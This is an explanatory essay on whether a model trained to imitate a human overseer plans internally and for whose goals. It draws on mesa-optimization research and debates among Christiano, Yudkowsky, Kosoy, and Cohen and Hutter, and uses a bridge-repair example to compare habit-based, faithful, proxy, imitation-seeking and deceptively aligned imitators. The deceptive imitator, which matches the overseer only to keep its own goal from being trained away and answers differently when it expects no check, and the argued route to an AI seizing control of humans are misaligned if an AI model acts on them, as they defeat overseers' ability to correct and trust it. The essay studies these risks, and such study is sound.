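# Telling a faithful simulation of an overseer's reasoning from a learned optimizer with its own objective

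## Why a model that imitates an overseer may plan internally

Machine-learning developers often train a model to copy people by recording how a person answers a set of questions and adjusting the model until its answers match. The overseer is the person, working alone or with help from copies of an earlier model, whose answers the model learns to reproduce. An imitator is a model trained to give the answer the overseer would give to the same input. Imitation is attractive for safety because a good copy of a careful person should behave about as well as that person does.

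People plan when they make decisions. An overseer deciding when a city should repair a bridge thinks of a few schedules, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one she likes best. A model that reliably predicts her answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked her yet, may end up doing something similar internally. If it does, it may be impossible to tell from its answers alone whose goals the planning serves.

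### Copying an overseer's answers

In its simplest form, imitation training uses pairs of a question *q* and the overseer's recorded answer *a*. The model is a neural network, a large calculation whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given *q*, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of *a*. It does this by reducing a loss, usually −log *p*(*a* | *q*) averaged over all the recorded pairs. If the model gives the overseer's answer a probability of 0.2, its loss on that question is about 1.6; at 0.8 the loss is about 0.2. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters. The loss does not measure how the network arrived at its probabilities.

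Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends this to questions that are too hard for the overseer alone. Suppose the current model can handle little beyond short factual questions, and the overseer can't settle the bridge question in the hour she has. In the amplification half of the round, she splits the question among five copies of the model, asking how much traffic crosses in July, how long the bearings will last, what night-time closures would cost, and so on. She notices that two of the answers conflict, has one of the copies check, and writes down that the city should close the bridge for three weeks in August.

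Her question and final answer then go into a training set with thousands of others that she produced the same way. Developers use this set to train a new model to give the final answer directly, without a human or helpers. This half is distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower overseer or of a team of humans and models. In the next round, the overseer works with copies of the new model on harder questions.

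The amount of human thought a model must imitate grows quickly with each round. If the overseer always consults five copies of the latest model and every distillation is perfect, the first model imitates one sitting of human thought, the second imitates six (the overseer's own plus five that the copies imitate), and the third imitates thirty-one. The third model has to produce in one go what a small committee would have reached by splitting up a problem, weighing options and choosing among them.

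All of this specifies what the model should imitate, but not what the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything. Some versions of the scheme try to address this by letting the overseer inspect the model's internal state during training, with help from earlier models she already trusts. That would work if she could get enough information out of the internal state, which is itself a hard problem.

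### What counts as search, and whose objective it is

Most of the vocabulary for this gap comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A route planner that generates paths and keeps the shortest is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, and the searching was done by the person who designed it.

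Gradient descent is itself an optimizer by this definition, because it searches for parameter settings with a low loss. It usually finds a network that does no searching of its own, but it may find one that does. A learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches for options that do well on an objective. This search is the inner search, and the standard it uses to rank options is the inner objective (mesa-objective in the paper). Nobody writes down the inner objective; it is whatever standard gradient descent happened to find that led to good scores in training. Once training is over, the model's outputs depend on the inner objective and no longer on the loss.

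The paper separates two problems. Outer alignment is getting the loss to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is getting the learned optimizer's objective to match the loss. Iterated amplification mainly addresses the outer problem. Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimizer as the whole trained network, considered as an algorithm, and warn against picturing it as a small agent somewhere inside the network.

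In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger defended defining an optimizer by its internals. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so a behavioural definition should make prediction easier. Hubinger agreed that selection is mostly on behaviour, but argued that a model that searches and a model that runs on a bundle of heuristics can produce identical results in training and then behave differently on new inputs. Which of the two a developer gets depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Those biases act on the internals, so asking whether they favour optimizers requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like on the inside.

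The definition is narrow, though, and one co-author, Vlad Mikulik, has not held to it firmly. In a later discussion, collected on the forum LessWrong in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah complained that readers came away worried about a model with a neatly separate search algorithm, world model and utility function. He wanted them to worry instead about any model whose behaviour on new inputs makes sense as the pursuit of a wrong goal, however it works inside. Mikulik largely agreed, and said he was happy to drop the claim that optimizers are a good description of agents. He kept the claim that a trained system's own goals will in general differ from the reward it got in training.

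Hubinger thought that humans probably count as optimizers but are "fairly non-central" examples. This matters more for imitators than for most models. If the overseer plans through a mixture of search, habit and second thoughts, an accurate copy will too, and anyone inspecting the model's internals may not find a distinct search process with a clear objective.

### Reasons to expect search, and reasons to doubt it

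In 2019 the case for learned optimizers was theoretical. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the paper's second section, expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Their central argument is about where the work of selection gets done. They measure that work in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Training has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search on each task costs *f*(*x*) of them, and whatever remains goes into tuning the network's fixed habits. If there are *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to spread across all of them, while the search applies in full to whichever task is at hand. The selection behind each task is then

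(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 1,000 bits and a 20-bit search uses 400 of them. With ten kinds of task, pure habit gives 100 bits per task and the searching network gives 60 + 20 = 80, so habit does better. With a hundred kinds of task, habit gives 10 and search gives 6 + 20 = 26. Search does better once *N* exceeds *f*(*x*)/*x*, which is 20 here. For a model imitating an overseer who takes questions on any subject, *N* is very large.

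Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and readers of the post objected to two of its assumptions. One reader argued that the cost of building a search can't be independent of the kind of task, since good search procedures exploit the structure of their problems. Hubinger and colleagues conceded this but said the cost only needs to be roughly independent. Another reader pointed out that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with a single prediction policy, which goes against the assumption that different tasks need completely different policies. This second objection seems to be a reason, both here and in similar arguments about language models, to treat *N* as smaller than the number of topics suggests.

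If one policy works for many subjects, the effective *N* is smaller than the number of subjects, and the pressure towards search is weaker.

The sharpest disagreement under the post was about heuristics. One commenter argued that a large enough set of heuristics can reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which should still play very well with its built-in tree search turned off. Another replied that without the search it plays chess at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and that nobody knew how much searching went on inside the network anyway. A third participant invented a game in which each move scrambles the position with a cryptographic hash, so that heuristics could not help and only looking ahead would work. The first commenter accepted the example but maintained the claim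 for "realistic" tasks, while admitting they had no definition of "realistic".

Imitation training is a form of supervised learning, in which each input comes with the correct output. One reader complained that the paper focuses on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and hardly touches this case, though a predictor trained on diverse enough data could also become a learned optimizer. In a later thread with Mikulik, Hubinger gave an argument that covers it. If every efficient algorithm that approximates the best possible policy has to perform a certain operation, then a network that approximates that policy must perform the operation itself. Gradient descent can't perform it for the network, because it updates the parameters only after the network has produced its output. In his example, a language model predicting what a person will say next has to work out from the prompt what she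 is trying to do, and then do that. Mikulik accepted the logic, provided that something rules out a giant lookup table filled in during training.

The argument therefore depends on the premise that a model can't efficiently reproduce the overseer's answers without reproducing her planning. This is probably false for routine questions. It becomes more plausible as the questions become more novel and the answers require longer deliberation, and iterated amplification pushes in that direction. But distillation is meant to produce a fast model, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for fast programs to work against learned search, while a preference for short programs favours it. They also expect memory for intermediate results to ease the time limit, and a language model has such memory when it writes out its working before answering.

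### Modelling a human, or becoming like one

Learning to model people may also lead a system to develop search. Hubinger and colleagues note that humans often act as optimizers, so reasoning about humans will probably involve reasoning about optimization, and a system that can do that can probably use the same mechanisms to optimize for itself. They add that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". Even a task that never mentions people could have this effect if people generated the training data.

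One commenter tested the reuse step by replacing "optimization" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't necessarily photosynthesize. Arithmetic is less clear, because the same rules apply but the machinery for thinking about arithmetic may differ from the machinery for doing a sum. The commenter conceded that optimization might be general enough to avoid this problem. An imitator seems closer to the arithmetic case, since predicting which schedule the overseer will choose may require comparing the schedules, which is a form of search.

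Another commenter questioned whether the result would be a learned optimizer, because a policy that uses optimization machinery to predict other agents, and perhaps to plan for itself, is choosing how to use that machinery. Someone replied that training would produce the whole system, which could use the machinery inside it for any purpose. The commenter agreed, but argued that such a policy *contains* an optimizer, whereas the paper's definition seemed to require that the policy *be* one.

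Mikulik answered that the passage "annoyingly conflates two senses of human modelling". In the first, the algorithm simulates human judgement as an external source of information and uses the result. In the second, which he took to be the point of the remark about internal motives, the algorithm becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to approximate what such a reasoner would say. The model is straightforwardly a learned optimizer only in the second sense, and only to the extent that a goal-directed human is one.

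Little of this need be visible in the answer to the bridge question. A model that consults a simulated overseer compares the schedules by what she cares about and reports the result, August, as its prediction of her answer. A model that has become like her also answers August, but it compares the schedules by standards that the whole model now uses to rank options. The loss is the same for both, and would be the same for a model that gave her answer only as a means to some other end, which the literature calls deceptive alignment.

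Shah asked whether the example assumes that the training objective is to predict human behaviour. Mikulik said that it probably does, and that the argument wouldn't apply to most objectives, though it is stronger for tasks closer to something distinctly human, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction. He called it "a pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence". An imitator meets Shah's condition because its whole training objective is to predict a human. But Mikulik was also unsure how often the best way to approximate human-like reasoning is to carry it out, and that doubt still applies to imitators.

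When an imitator gives the overseer's answers and compares plans internally, that search may be a simulation of her reasoning, using her goals as the model represents them. It may instead serve an objective of the model's own that has so far led to the same answers. Can anyone tell which it is from the model's behavior or the contents of its trained network?

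## Imitators that give the same answers for different reasons

An imitator that matches the overseer on every training question could work in at least five different ways. One involves no search, and the other four involve search, each with a different standard for ranking options. The difference in standards may not show until the model is given a question unlike those in training.

A smaller version of the bridge problem shows how this can happen. Suppose each repair schedule has a speed *s*, how quickly the work gets done, and a harm *h*, how much trouble it causes people living nearby. The overseer picks the schedule with the highest *s* − 3*h*, so she accepts an extra unit of harm only when it adds more than three units of speed. The training data consist of one menu of three schedules, written as (*s*, *h*): (5, 0), (6, 1) and (2, 0). She scores them 5, 3 and 2 and answers (5, 0). After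 training, the model meets a new menu, (5, 0) and (10, 2). She would score these 5 and 4 and answer (5, 0) again.

### Five imitators

A habit-based imitator chooses an answer from features of the menu, without scoring the schedules. It might answer (5, 0) whenever that schedule is available, or pick whichever schedule is listed first. Both habits fit the training menu perfectly. With thousands of training menus, the habits would have to be much subtler, but they could still keep the loss low on almost anything that resembles the training data.

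A faithful simulation works through the schedules as the overseer would, scoring each one by the model's representation of her goals. Here it computes *s* − *wh* for each schedule, where *w* is the model's estimate of how much she minds harm, and outputs the schedule with the highest score. If the estimate is right, *w* is 3.

A proxy search scores the schedules by a fixed objective that doesn't refer to the overseer, in this case *s* − 2*h*. It passes as an imitator only because this objective happens to pick her answers in training. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not robustly on new data. Their example is a program that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching a door, but a program with the objective "reach something red" would earn the same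 reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the program may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects.

An imitation-seeking optimizer ranks possible answers by how well they would match the overseer's, and matching is its final goal. It uses speed and harm only as evidence about what she will say. It may well run a simulation of her to predict her answer, so both kinds of model can contain the same machinery. A faithful simulation outputs the simulated choice directly, whereas an imitation-seeking optimizer uses that choice in a further search for the output that will match.

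A deceptively aligned imitator has some other goal and gives the overseer's answers as a means to it. Suppose its only goal is speed. It ranks (6, 1) first on the training menu, but it also predicts that any answer other than the overseer's will raise the loss and lead gradient descent to change its parameters, possibly including the goal, so it gives her answer, (5, 0). In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to a list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that at some level of capability a very wide range of motivations would lead a system to minimize its training loss, because a low loss helps it preserve its influence. Whether imitation training would ever produce such a system is contested. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) count the argument from deceptive alignment among six they think are mistaken.

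| Imitator | What it ranks, and by what standard | Training menu | New menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-based | Nothing | (5, 0) | Depends on the habit |
| Faithful simulation | Schedules, by the overseer's goals as the model represents them | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Proxy search | Schedules, by *s* − 2*h* | (5, 0) | (10, 2) |
| Imitation-seeking optimizer | Answers, by how well they match hers | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
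| Deceptively aligned imitator | Answers, by what they do for its own goal | (5, 0) | (5, 0) if matching her still serves that goal, otherwise (10, 2) |

The proxy search scores the options on the training menu 5, 4 and 2, so it picks the same option as the overseer. It scores the options on the new menu 5 and 6, so it picks a different option from the overseer. This proxy gives harm a weight of 2, but any weight between 1 and 2.5 would match the overseer in training and then differ on the new menu, because any weight above 1 gives (5, 0) on the training menu and any weight below 2.5 gives (10, 2) on the new one. A proxy with a weight below 1 would have picked (6, 1) in training, and gradient descent would have corrected it.

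The table's entry for the faithful simulation is slightly optimistic, because the model can't determine from one menu whether the overseer's weight is 2 or 3. The entry assumes that the model learned the weight from another source, perhaps from notes in which she explains her decisions. If the model represents her weight as 2, it will switch to (10, 2) just as the proxy search does, and the two will give different answers only if her goals change and the model learns of the change. The imitation-seeking optimizer can make the same mistake, since it has to predict her answer before it can match it.

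The habit-based imitator may be right on the new menu by luck. Answering (5, 0) whenever possible gives the right answer. So does taking the first schedule on the list, but that habit fails if (10, 2) is listed first.

The deceptively aligned imitator's answer depends on whether it still has a reason to match the overseer. If it treats the new menu as more training, or predicts that somebody will check the answer, it gives (5, 0). On the training menu, it gives an answer that is second-best by its own goal, whereas a proxy search always gives the answer it ranks first.

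Someone who sees the model answer (10, 2) knows that it no longer matches the overseer, but the cause could be a proxy, a poor estimate of her goals, a bad habit or deception. They can conclude even less from an answer of (5, 0).

### Search before imitation, or imitation before search

Christiano has another way of sorting these cases, which came out of his argument with Yudkowsky about whether imitation can produce powerful AI. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky was fairly confident that it can't, because too much of human thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. He thought the previous five years of progress in language modelling had brought the chance to about 50-50 that training on human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world.

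In the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky's point was about safety, not feasibility. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that developers can certainly build powerful systems by having them imitate human thinking, but that taking this far enough produces a strong learned optimizer that works out how to imitate that thinking.

Christiano replied that the key question is whether a misaligned learned optimizer appears before or after the model's behaviour becomes superhuman. He then distinguished two ways an optimizer can relate to the imitation. It is upstream if its search produces the matching answers, and downstream if it optimizes only because it is imitating something that optimizes. He expected most real outcomes to be messier than either extreme, but thought the distinction was central to the argument.

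Most of the five cases are easy to place. The faithful simulation is downstream, since it compares schedules only because the overseer does, and would stop if she started flipping a coin instead. The imitation-seeking optimizer is the clearest upstream case. The deceptively aligned imitator is also upstream, because it finds the overseer's answers by searching for a way to serve its own goal. The habit-based imitator has no inner search, so the distinction doesn't apply to it.

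The proxy search is harder to classify. Read literally, Christiano's definition makes it upstream, since the answers that match the overseer's result from its search for *s* − 2*h*, but matching her answers isn't the search's objective. It could also have started out downstream. Training might first produce a rough simulation of the overseer, then gradually reduce it to a fixed formula that no longer depends on any representation of her. It is unclear when in that process the optimizer stops being downstream, and Christiano probably had this sort of messiness in mind.

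One participant objected that the question of timing is trivial, because superhuman behaviour requires optimization and so an optimizer has to come first. The reply was that a system can also be superhuman by imitating subhuman behaviour quickly, imitating people who have help, or planning with a human-level imitation as one of its parts. Iterated amplification relies on all of these, and if distillation works as Christiano hopes, any search the model does will still derive from a person's. Even if some optimizer must come first, the objection doesn't show that it would be misaligned.

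### What the language models of 2022 showed

Christiano's evidence was that the language models of the time looked strongly like downstream cases. It was much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate a person who was optimizing than by making them solve a hard problem in order to predict a person.

Suppose a text gives a difficult scheduling puzzle and the next word is the name of the best schedule, with no working shown. An upstream optimizer, which searches for the best prediction, would try to solve the puzzle in order to predict the word. A downstream optimizer does much better when the text shows a person working through the schedules one by one, because it can copy those steps. Christiano observed that models needed the second kind of text. This is a fairly direct test of the distinction, but a model without enough computation to solve the puzzle in one step will fail on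 the first text whatever its objective.

Christiano treated each stronger model that still showed this pattern as weak evidence that the change to upstream optimizers would come later than Yudkowsky thought. He didn't claim that the models contradicted a prediction of Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky hadn't said when he expected the change. Christiano also saw weak evidence in how closely the gap between chimpanzees and humans is tied to language, presumably because it suggests that people learned much of their ability to reason from one another.

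He also conceded that a model trained on examples of what someone would do "if I were trying to be nice" is more likely in the end to learn to imitate the physical process that produces the examples than to absorb a general habit of niceness. Real training data have flaws, and a model that predicts the process also predicts the flaws correctly. In the bridge example, the process includes whoever types the overseer's answers into the training set, along with their typing errors. A reader who agreed with nearly everything else in the post said they would want to know how the system was trained before deciding which outcome was more likely, and would probably still be unsure.

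It is unclear how much of this applies to the models of 2025 and 2026. Developers still begin with imitation, but they also train these models by reinforcement learning on outcomes, which rewards correct answers and finished tasks whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, discusses this step in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of its 2022 posts.

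Kosoy first explains why developers fine-tune imitators by reinforcement learning. The imitation loss doesn't distinguish between features of an answer that matter and features that don't. A model predicting the overseer's reply about the bridge is penalized as much for misjudging whether she uses British or American spelling as for an equally large misjudgement of the facts. Imitating a person well enough to solve a task is therefore harder than solving the task, and an agent built for the task should need far fewer resources. Fine-tuning closes some of that gap, but in Kosoy's view it gives up whatever safety imitation offered, because the resulting system is "no longer a simulation of humans but something else entirely".

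The two menus illustrate her point. Suppose an accurate faithful simulation is trained further on results, with a reward of *s* − 2*h* because the graders underestimate harm. On the new menu its answer of (5, 0) earns 5, while (10, 2) would have earned 6, so training pushes it away from the overseer's answer. The model could lower the weight on harm inside the simulation, which would then no longer simulate any real person, pick up a habit of favouring fast schedules, or develop a search for whatever the graders reward. All three would change its answers in the same way.

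Christiano's evidence seems to carry over to the imitation stage and not much further. He compared two ways of getting optimization out of a model, and outcome training adds a third, rewarding the optimization directly. Good planning by a model from 2026 is therefore no longer a sign that the model is copying a planner. Part of the original picture may still hold, because reinforcement learning starts from an imitator and at first can only strengthen the kinds of reasoning the imitator already produces. Christiano also noted that many techniques lie between copying individual reasoning steps and optimizing end to end on outcomes. The more of a model's training falls at the outcome end of this range, the less we can learn about it from the models of 2022.

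### Kosoy's argument for an earlier change

Christiano asked for an argument about when upstream optimizers would take over, and Kosoy offered one in the same discussion. She warned that some of the ideas had only become clear to her that day. If she is right, pure imitation would eventually produce an upstream optimizer even without reinforcement learning.

Kosoy assumes that an imitator learns roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would with a "bounded simplicity prior". This reasoner considers many hypotheses about what is producing its data. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of about 2^−*K*, where *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and it excludes or marks down hypotheses that take too much computation to run. Kosoy thought that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learn in roughly this way.

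A reasoner of this kind can usually converge on exact imitation only if its hypotheses include the true source of the data, which here is a human brain. The networks of 2022 were too small to contain a brain, or even an approximation of one whose errors look like random noise. Kosoy expected that as networks grow, they would reach a stage where the brain is among the hypotheses but has a very low weight, because it takes so many bits to describe.

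Brains are complicated but not random. Evolutionary history, for instance, explains a good deal about them. A sophisticated enough reasoner could infer some of the brain's features from what it knows about the rest of the world, so the reasoner's own description wouldn't have to list them. Kosoy doubted that an ordinary predictive model could do this by simulating the whole world, including the brain. The simulation would take too much computation, and it would need what she calls bridge rules, which connect the simulated world to the particular stream of data that the imitator receives. These rules would add bits to the model's description.

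That leaves hypotheses that are themselves reasoners, and that reason better than the training process around them. As a made-up example, suppose the brain takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a reasoner takes 300 bits and can infer half of the brain's features, leaving 500 bits to spell out. The reasoner's total is 800 bits, so its starting weight is 2^200 times that of the plain description of the brain. If both predict the overseer's answers equally well, no amount of training data changes that ratio.

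So far the argument favours clever inference, which needn't have goals. Kosoy's last premise is that inference at this level can't be fully separated from goal-directed action. She bases this on infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism, two theories of rational agents that she works on. If so, the winning hypotheses are agents. She describes the winner as a fairly simple "deity" that takes fairly little computation and made the data the way they are because this benefits it. Of the five imitators, this is closest to the deceptively aligned one.

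She concluded that the change should come before an AI system succeeds at any task that takes reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from their place in the world. She couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, but found it very believable that the language models of 2022 had not reached it.

Most of the danger in the argument comes from its premise about agency, which has the least independent support. Another participant restated the argument without Kosoy's theories and reached a much milder conclusion. In that version, a model learns that people reason in several ways, such as by deduction, by analogy or by searching visual memory, and it searches for the one that best fits the context. This is simpler than learning the evolutionary and cultural history that explains why people use each one. Such a model is upstream because it optimizes in order to imitate,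 but nothing in this version gives it any other goal.

The opening assumption is also doubtful, for a reason Kosoy later gave. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, she observes that alignment researchers tend to reason about generalization with something like a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that weights programs by their length. She calls this a great starting point, but says deep learning is known not to work that way, because even the simple bounded versions would take too much computation.

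### The reply from speed

One commenter broadly accepted Kosoy's argument but thought she was measuring the wrong thing. To reason better than the training process, a hypothesis has to do better than gradient descent, which is very simple to describe but takes an enormous amount of computation to run. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore makes such hypotheses look easy to find, while a speed prior, which favours fast programs, makes them look hard to find. The commenter argued that the speed prior is the better guide as long as a model uses much less computation to produce an answer than its developers used to train it.

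Kosoy first took this as a proposal to penalize slow models, and was not optimistic about it. She thought emulating a brain takes so much computation that adding an agent would probably increase the total only slightly, and the agent needn't work like existing learning algorithms. The penalty would have to be extreme to rule out the agent but still allow the brain emulation. Developers can shape a prior only so far and still have a system that learns, and an extreme penalty might also make the model generalize worse. The most appealing version she knew of was Christiano's idea of looking for minimal circuits, which only works for inputs of a fixed size.

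Christiano's own post describes another problem with speed penalties. If the simplest successful model is a learned optimizer, a speed penalty may lead it to search internally for a policy that is quick to *find*, even if it is slow to run, because the search takes most of the total time. The penalty on the whole model then doesn't favor a fast policy inside it.

The commenter replied that they were describing what training will find, not proposing a penalty. They thought speed was a better predictor because many simple hypotheses take too long to compute for a transformer to represent them. Kosoy answered that the word "bounded" already covered this. Her prior limits computation, either by excluding hypotheses that need too much of it or by giving hypotheses less weight the more they need.

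The commenter's reason for betting on running time as the better predictor was that there are many simple ways to turn computation into optimization, but few fast ways to turn extra complexity into it. Another participant defended simplicity, arguing that ordinary training uses regularization, which discourages unnecessarily complex parameter settings and so acts much more like a preference for simplicity than for speed. Training doesn't reward a network for being faster than gradient descent. Speed matters only as a cutoff that excludes algorithms too slow to fit in the network, and the cutoff would be important only if good solutions were rare and barely fitted. In practice good solutions seem to be plentiful.

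The speed argument seems strong against the claim that such agents are easy to find, but weaker against the claim that they will eventually appear, which the commenter accepted anyway. It has probably also weakened since 2022. It requires the computation used per answer to stay small compared with the computation used in training, and models that write out long reasoning before answering use more per answer.

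### The objection that this is only inner alignment

Some readers of the discussion thought the upstream and downstream labels were an unnecessary complication. One asked whether the distinction was just between inner alignment and misalignment with respect to the human behaviour in the training data, and pointed out that a model imitating an optimizer is still an optimizer. Another agreed. If the real claim is that models which optimize in order to imitate will generalize better or pursue simpler goals, it would be clearer to base the distinction on generalization or simplicity of goals.

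A faithful simulation of an overseer is still an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for options that score well on an objective it represents. It can be harmful even though its search derives from the overseer's reasoning, which at best means that it searches about as hard as she does and for the things she wants.

The claim that the distinction merely renames inner alignment is weaker. In the strict sense, a model is inner aligned if its objective matches the loss, which for an imitator rewards agreement with the overseer. The imitation-seeking optimizer has exactly that objective and is upstream, while the faithful simulation is downstream and ranks schedules by speed and harm instead. In a looser sense, inner alignment could mean agreement with the overseer's answers on every input. An accurate faithful simulation and an accurate imitation-seeking optimizer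 would then both count as aligned, although the first is downstream and the second is upstream. The deceptively aligned imitator would count as misaligned, although it is also upstream.

There is a stronger case for sorting models by how they generalize, since their users care about how they behave on new inputs. But this requires finding inputs on which the models differ. On the menu of (5, 0) and (10, 2), the faithful simulation, the imitation-seeking optimizer and a deceptively aligned imitator that expects a check all answer (5, 0). Predicting which of them will answer differently on a later menu requires knowing what produced each model's answer on this one.

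## Reasoning run on another person's goals

A faithful simulation of the overseer uses her standards to compare repair schedules and pick one. The model that runs it contains working planning machinery. It is unclear whether that machinery has an objective of its own or only helps predict the overseer's choices.

### From simulating a planner to containing one

In January 2023 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (choosing actions by whether they lead to a goal), the ability to do those things is somewhere inside it. He had already made a similar point about oracles, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for AI systems that only answer questions, and thought it should be clearer for systems that imitate humans.

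A model that reliably predicts what an accountant will write under a new column of figures has to be able to add, or do something equivalent. Hubinger's argument about language models supports the same conclusion about planning.

But this is a claim about an ability, and a system can have an ability without using it for any purpose of its own. A detective, for example, can work out how a burglar would enter a house without intending to rob it. Cohen and Hutter add a second step to Yudkowsky's remark to argue that there is a danger, and call the result the rational subroutine argument. They argue that an imitator that can simulate human means-end reasoning must contain a subroutine (a part of a program that does one job) that does such reasoning, and that this subroutine will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do so.

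Cohen and Hutter reject this argument. They think their version is at least as thorough as the original, but the passage they cite from Yudkowsky covers only the first step. His remark about the ability can still be true if the second step fails.

### Human planning stops early

Cohen and Hutter think the argument conflates two kinds of means-end reasoning. Human reasoning is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", while an optimal reasoner considers every resource it could ever reach and might conclude that controlling humanity is a useful step towards almost any goal. A model that predicts people has to simulate the human kind. They see no reason to assume that simulating the optimal kind would help it predict anything on Earth.

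Imitation training rewards a model for matching the overseer's choices, even when other choices would serve her goals better. Suppose a menu lists twenty schedules, and the overseer, short of time, reads the first four and picks the best of those. By her own standards, the best schedule on the menu is the seventeenth. A model that searches the whole menu will choose the seventeenth and incur a high loss, while a model that stops where she stops will give the right answer. If the overseer became a better planner, she would get more of what she wants, but a more capable imitator should only copy her more closely, including her stopping after four schedules.

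Another of Yudkowsky's arguments supports the opposite view. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), he points out that OpenAI trains its GPT models on a task that is harder than being a human. For example, a training text might report the schedule that a team of engineers found after a month of calculation, and the model has to predict that schedule without a month to work it out. He concludes that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do. One critic agreed that the prediction task isn't capped at human level, but thought that parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning from there were confused or wrong.

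The claim that an imitator plans only as well as a human therefore seems safest when each answer comes from one person's unaided thought. Iterated amplification deliberately goes beyond this. If a person can compare four schedules in one sitting, a third-round model that imitates thirty-one sittings could have to reproduce a comparison of up to 124 schedules. The model's planning is still limited, but developers raise the limits with each round.

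Limited planners can also do a lot of harm, as people regularly do. Cohen and Hutter are arguing about human extinction, where the limits matter a great deal, but the limits matter less for smaller harms such as a badly chosen bridge closure.

### A plan that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter think the rational subroutine argument also makes a more basic mistake about what planning does. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of available actions, and a model of how those actions affect the world. It returns the action or sequence of actions whose predicted outcome best meets the goal, but it does not carry them out.

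In their example, the goal is to have computers manufactured, the available actions are keystrokes, and the routine's model of effects includes the fact that keystrokes can send emails and access a bank account. The routine returns a long list of keystrokes, which might order parts from a supplier and pay for them. No computers will be made from this plan unless somebody or something presses the keys, and Cohen and Hutter say nobody has argued that the routine, or any other subroutine in the imitator, would do so.

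They consider one exception. When the planning routine finishes, it leaves certain values in certain memory locations of the machine that runs it, which is a small physical effect. If the actions available to the routine were to write values into exactly those locations, returning the plan would also carry it out, with whatever effects those values have on the world. But the only reason given for thinking that the imitator contains a planning routine is that it needs one to imitate people. People's plans consist of actions like keystrokes, phone calls and meetings, so imitating them never requires running the routine with memory writes as its actions. An argument for danger would have to explain why the routine would receive such unusual actions as input.

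On this account, the routine has no goal of its own. It would plan just as readily to stop people from manufacturing computers if given that goal as input.

### When the prediction is the action

The objection works well for a model that only makes forecasts. It works less well for an imitator that does the overseer's job.

Suppose a building contractor uses a trained model to predict what the overseer will decide about the bridge. The model outputs a closure in August, so the contractor hires workers for then. The bridge stays open unless the overseer decides to close it. Now suppose the city gives the same model the overseer's job and connects it to the system that closes roads. The model does the same calculation and produces the same output, but now that output causes the bridge to close in August.

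In the second case, the link that Cohen and Hutter find missing is present. The developers created it, so no subroutine had to. An imitator is useful for this job only if something acts on its outputs.

The same goes for the plan to manufacture computers. Suppose a model imitates a factory owner and a program presses each key the model predicts. The emails go out, the bank transfers the money, and eventually a factory makes the computers. If a supplier refuses the order, the refusal enters the model's next input, and the model predicts the owner's response, which may be to find another supplier. The whole system keeps working towards making computers and gets around obstacles much as the owner would. It seems to pursue a goal, even though its planning routine still only returns plans.

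Cohen and Hutter's objection still applies fully to plans further inside the simulation. The overseer may wonder how a dishonest contractor would drag out the repairs, and a model that simulates her may have to work out the contractor's plan. That plan affects the output only through what she would do about it, such as adding a penalty clause to the contract.

For the overseer's own simulated plan, there is a weaker assurance that she would have taken the action if the three inputs (goal, beliefs and available actions) were hers. Getting her goal right isn't enough. Her goal is *s* − 3*h*, so given a choice of (5, 0) and (10, 2), she scores the schedules 5 and 4 and picks (5, 0). If the model has this goal exactly right but wrongly represents her as believing that the fast schedule, (10, 2), causes a harm of 1, it scores that schedule 7 and carries it out. The set of actions can also be wrong.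 If the model adds a schedule of (9, 1) that she couldn't choose without the council's approval, that schedule scores 6 and beats (5, 0).

The simulation has to use the overseer's inputs even where she is mistaken. If the fast schedule causes a harm of 1 but she believes it causes 2, an accurate prediction uses 2, so the model has to leave its own, more accurate information out of the simulation.

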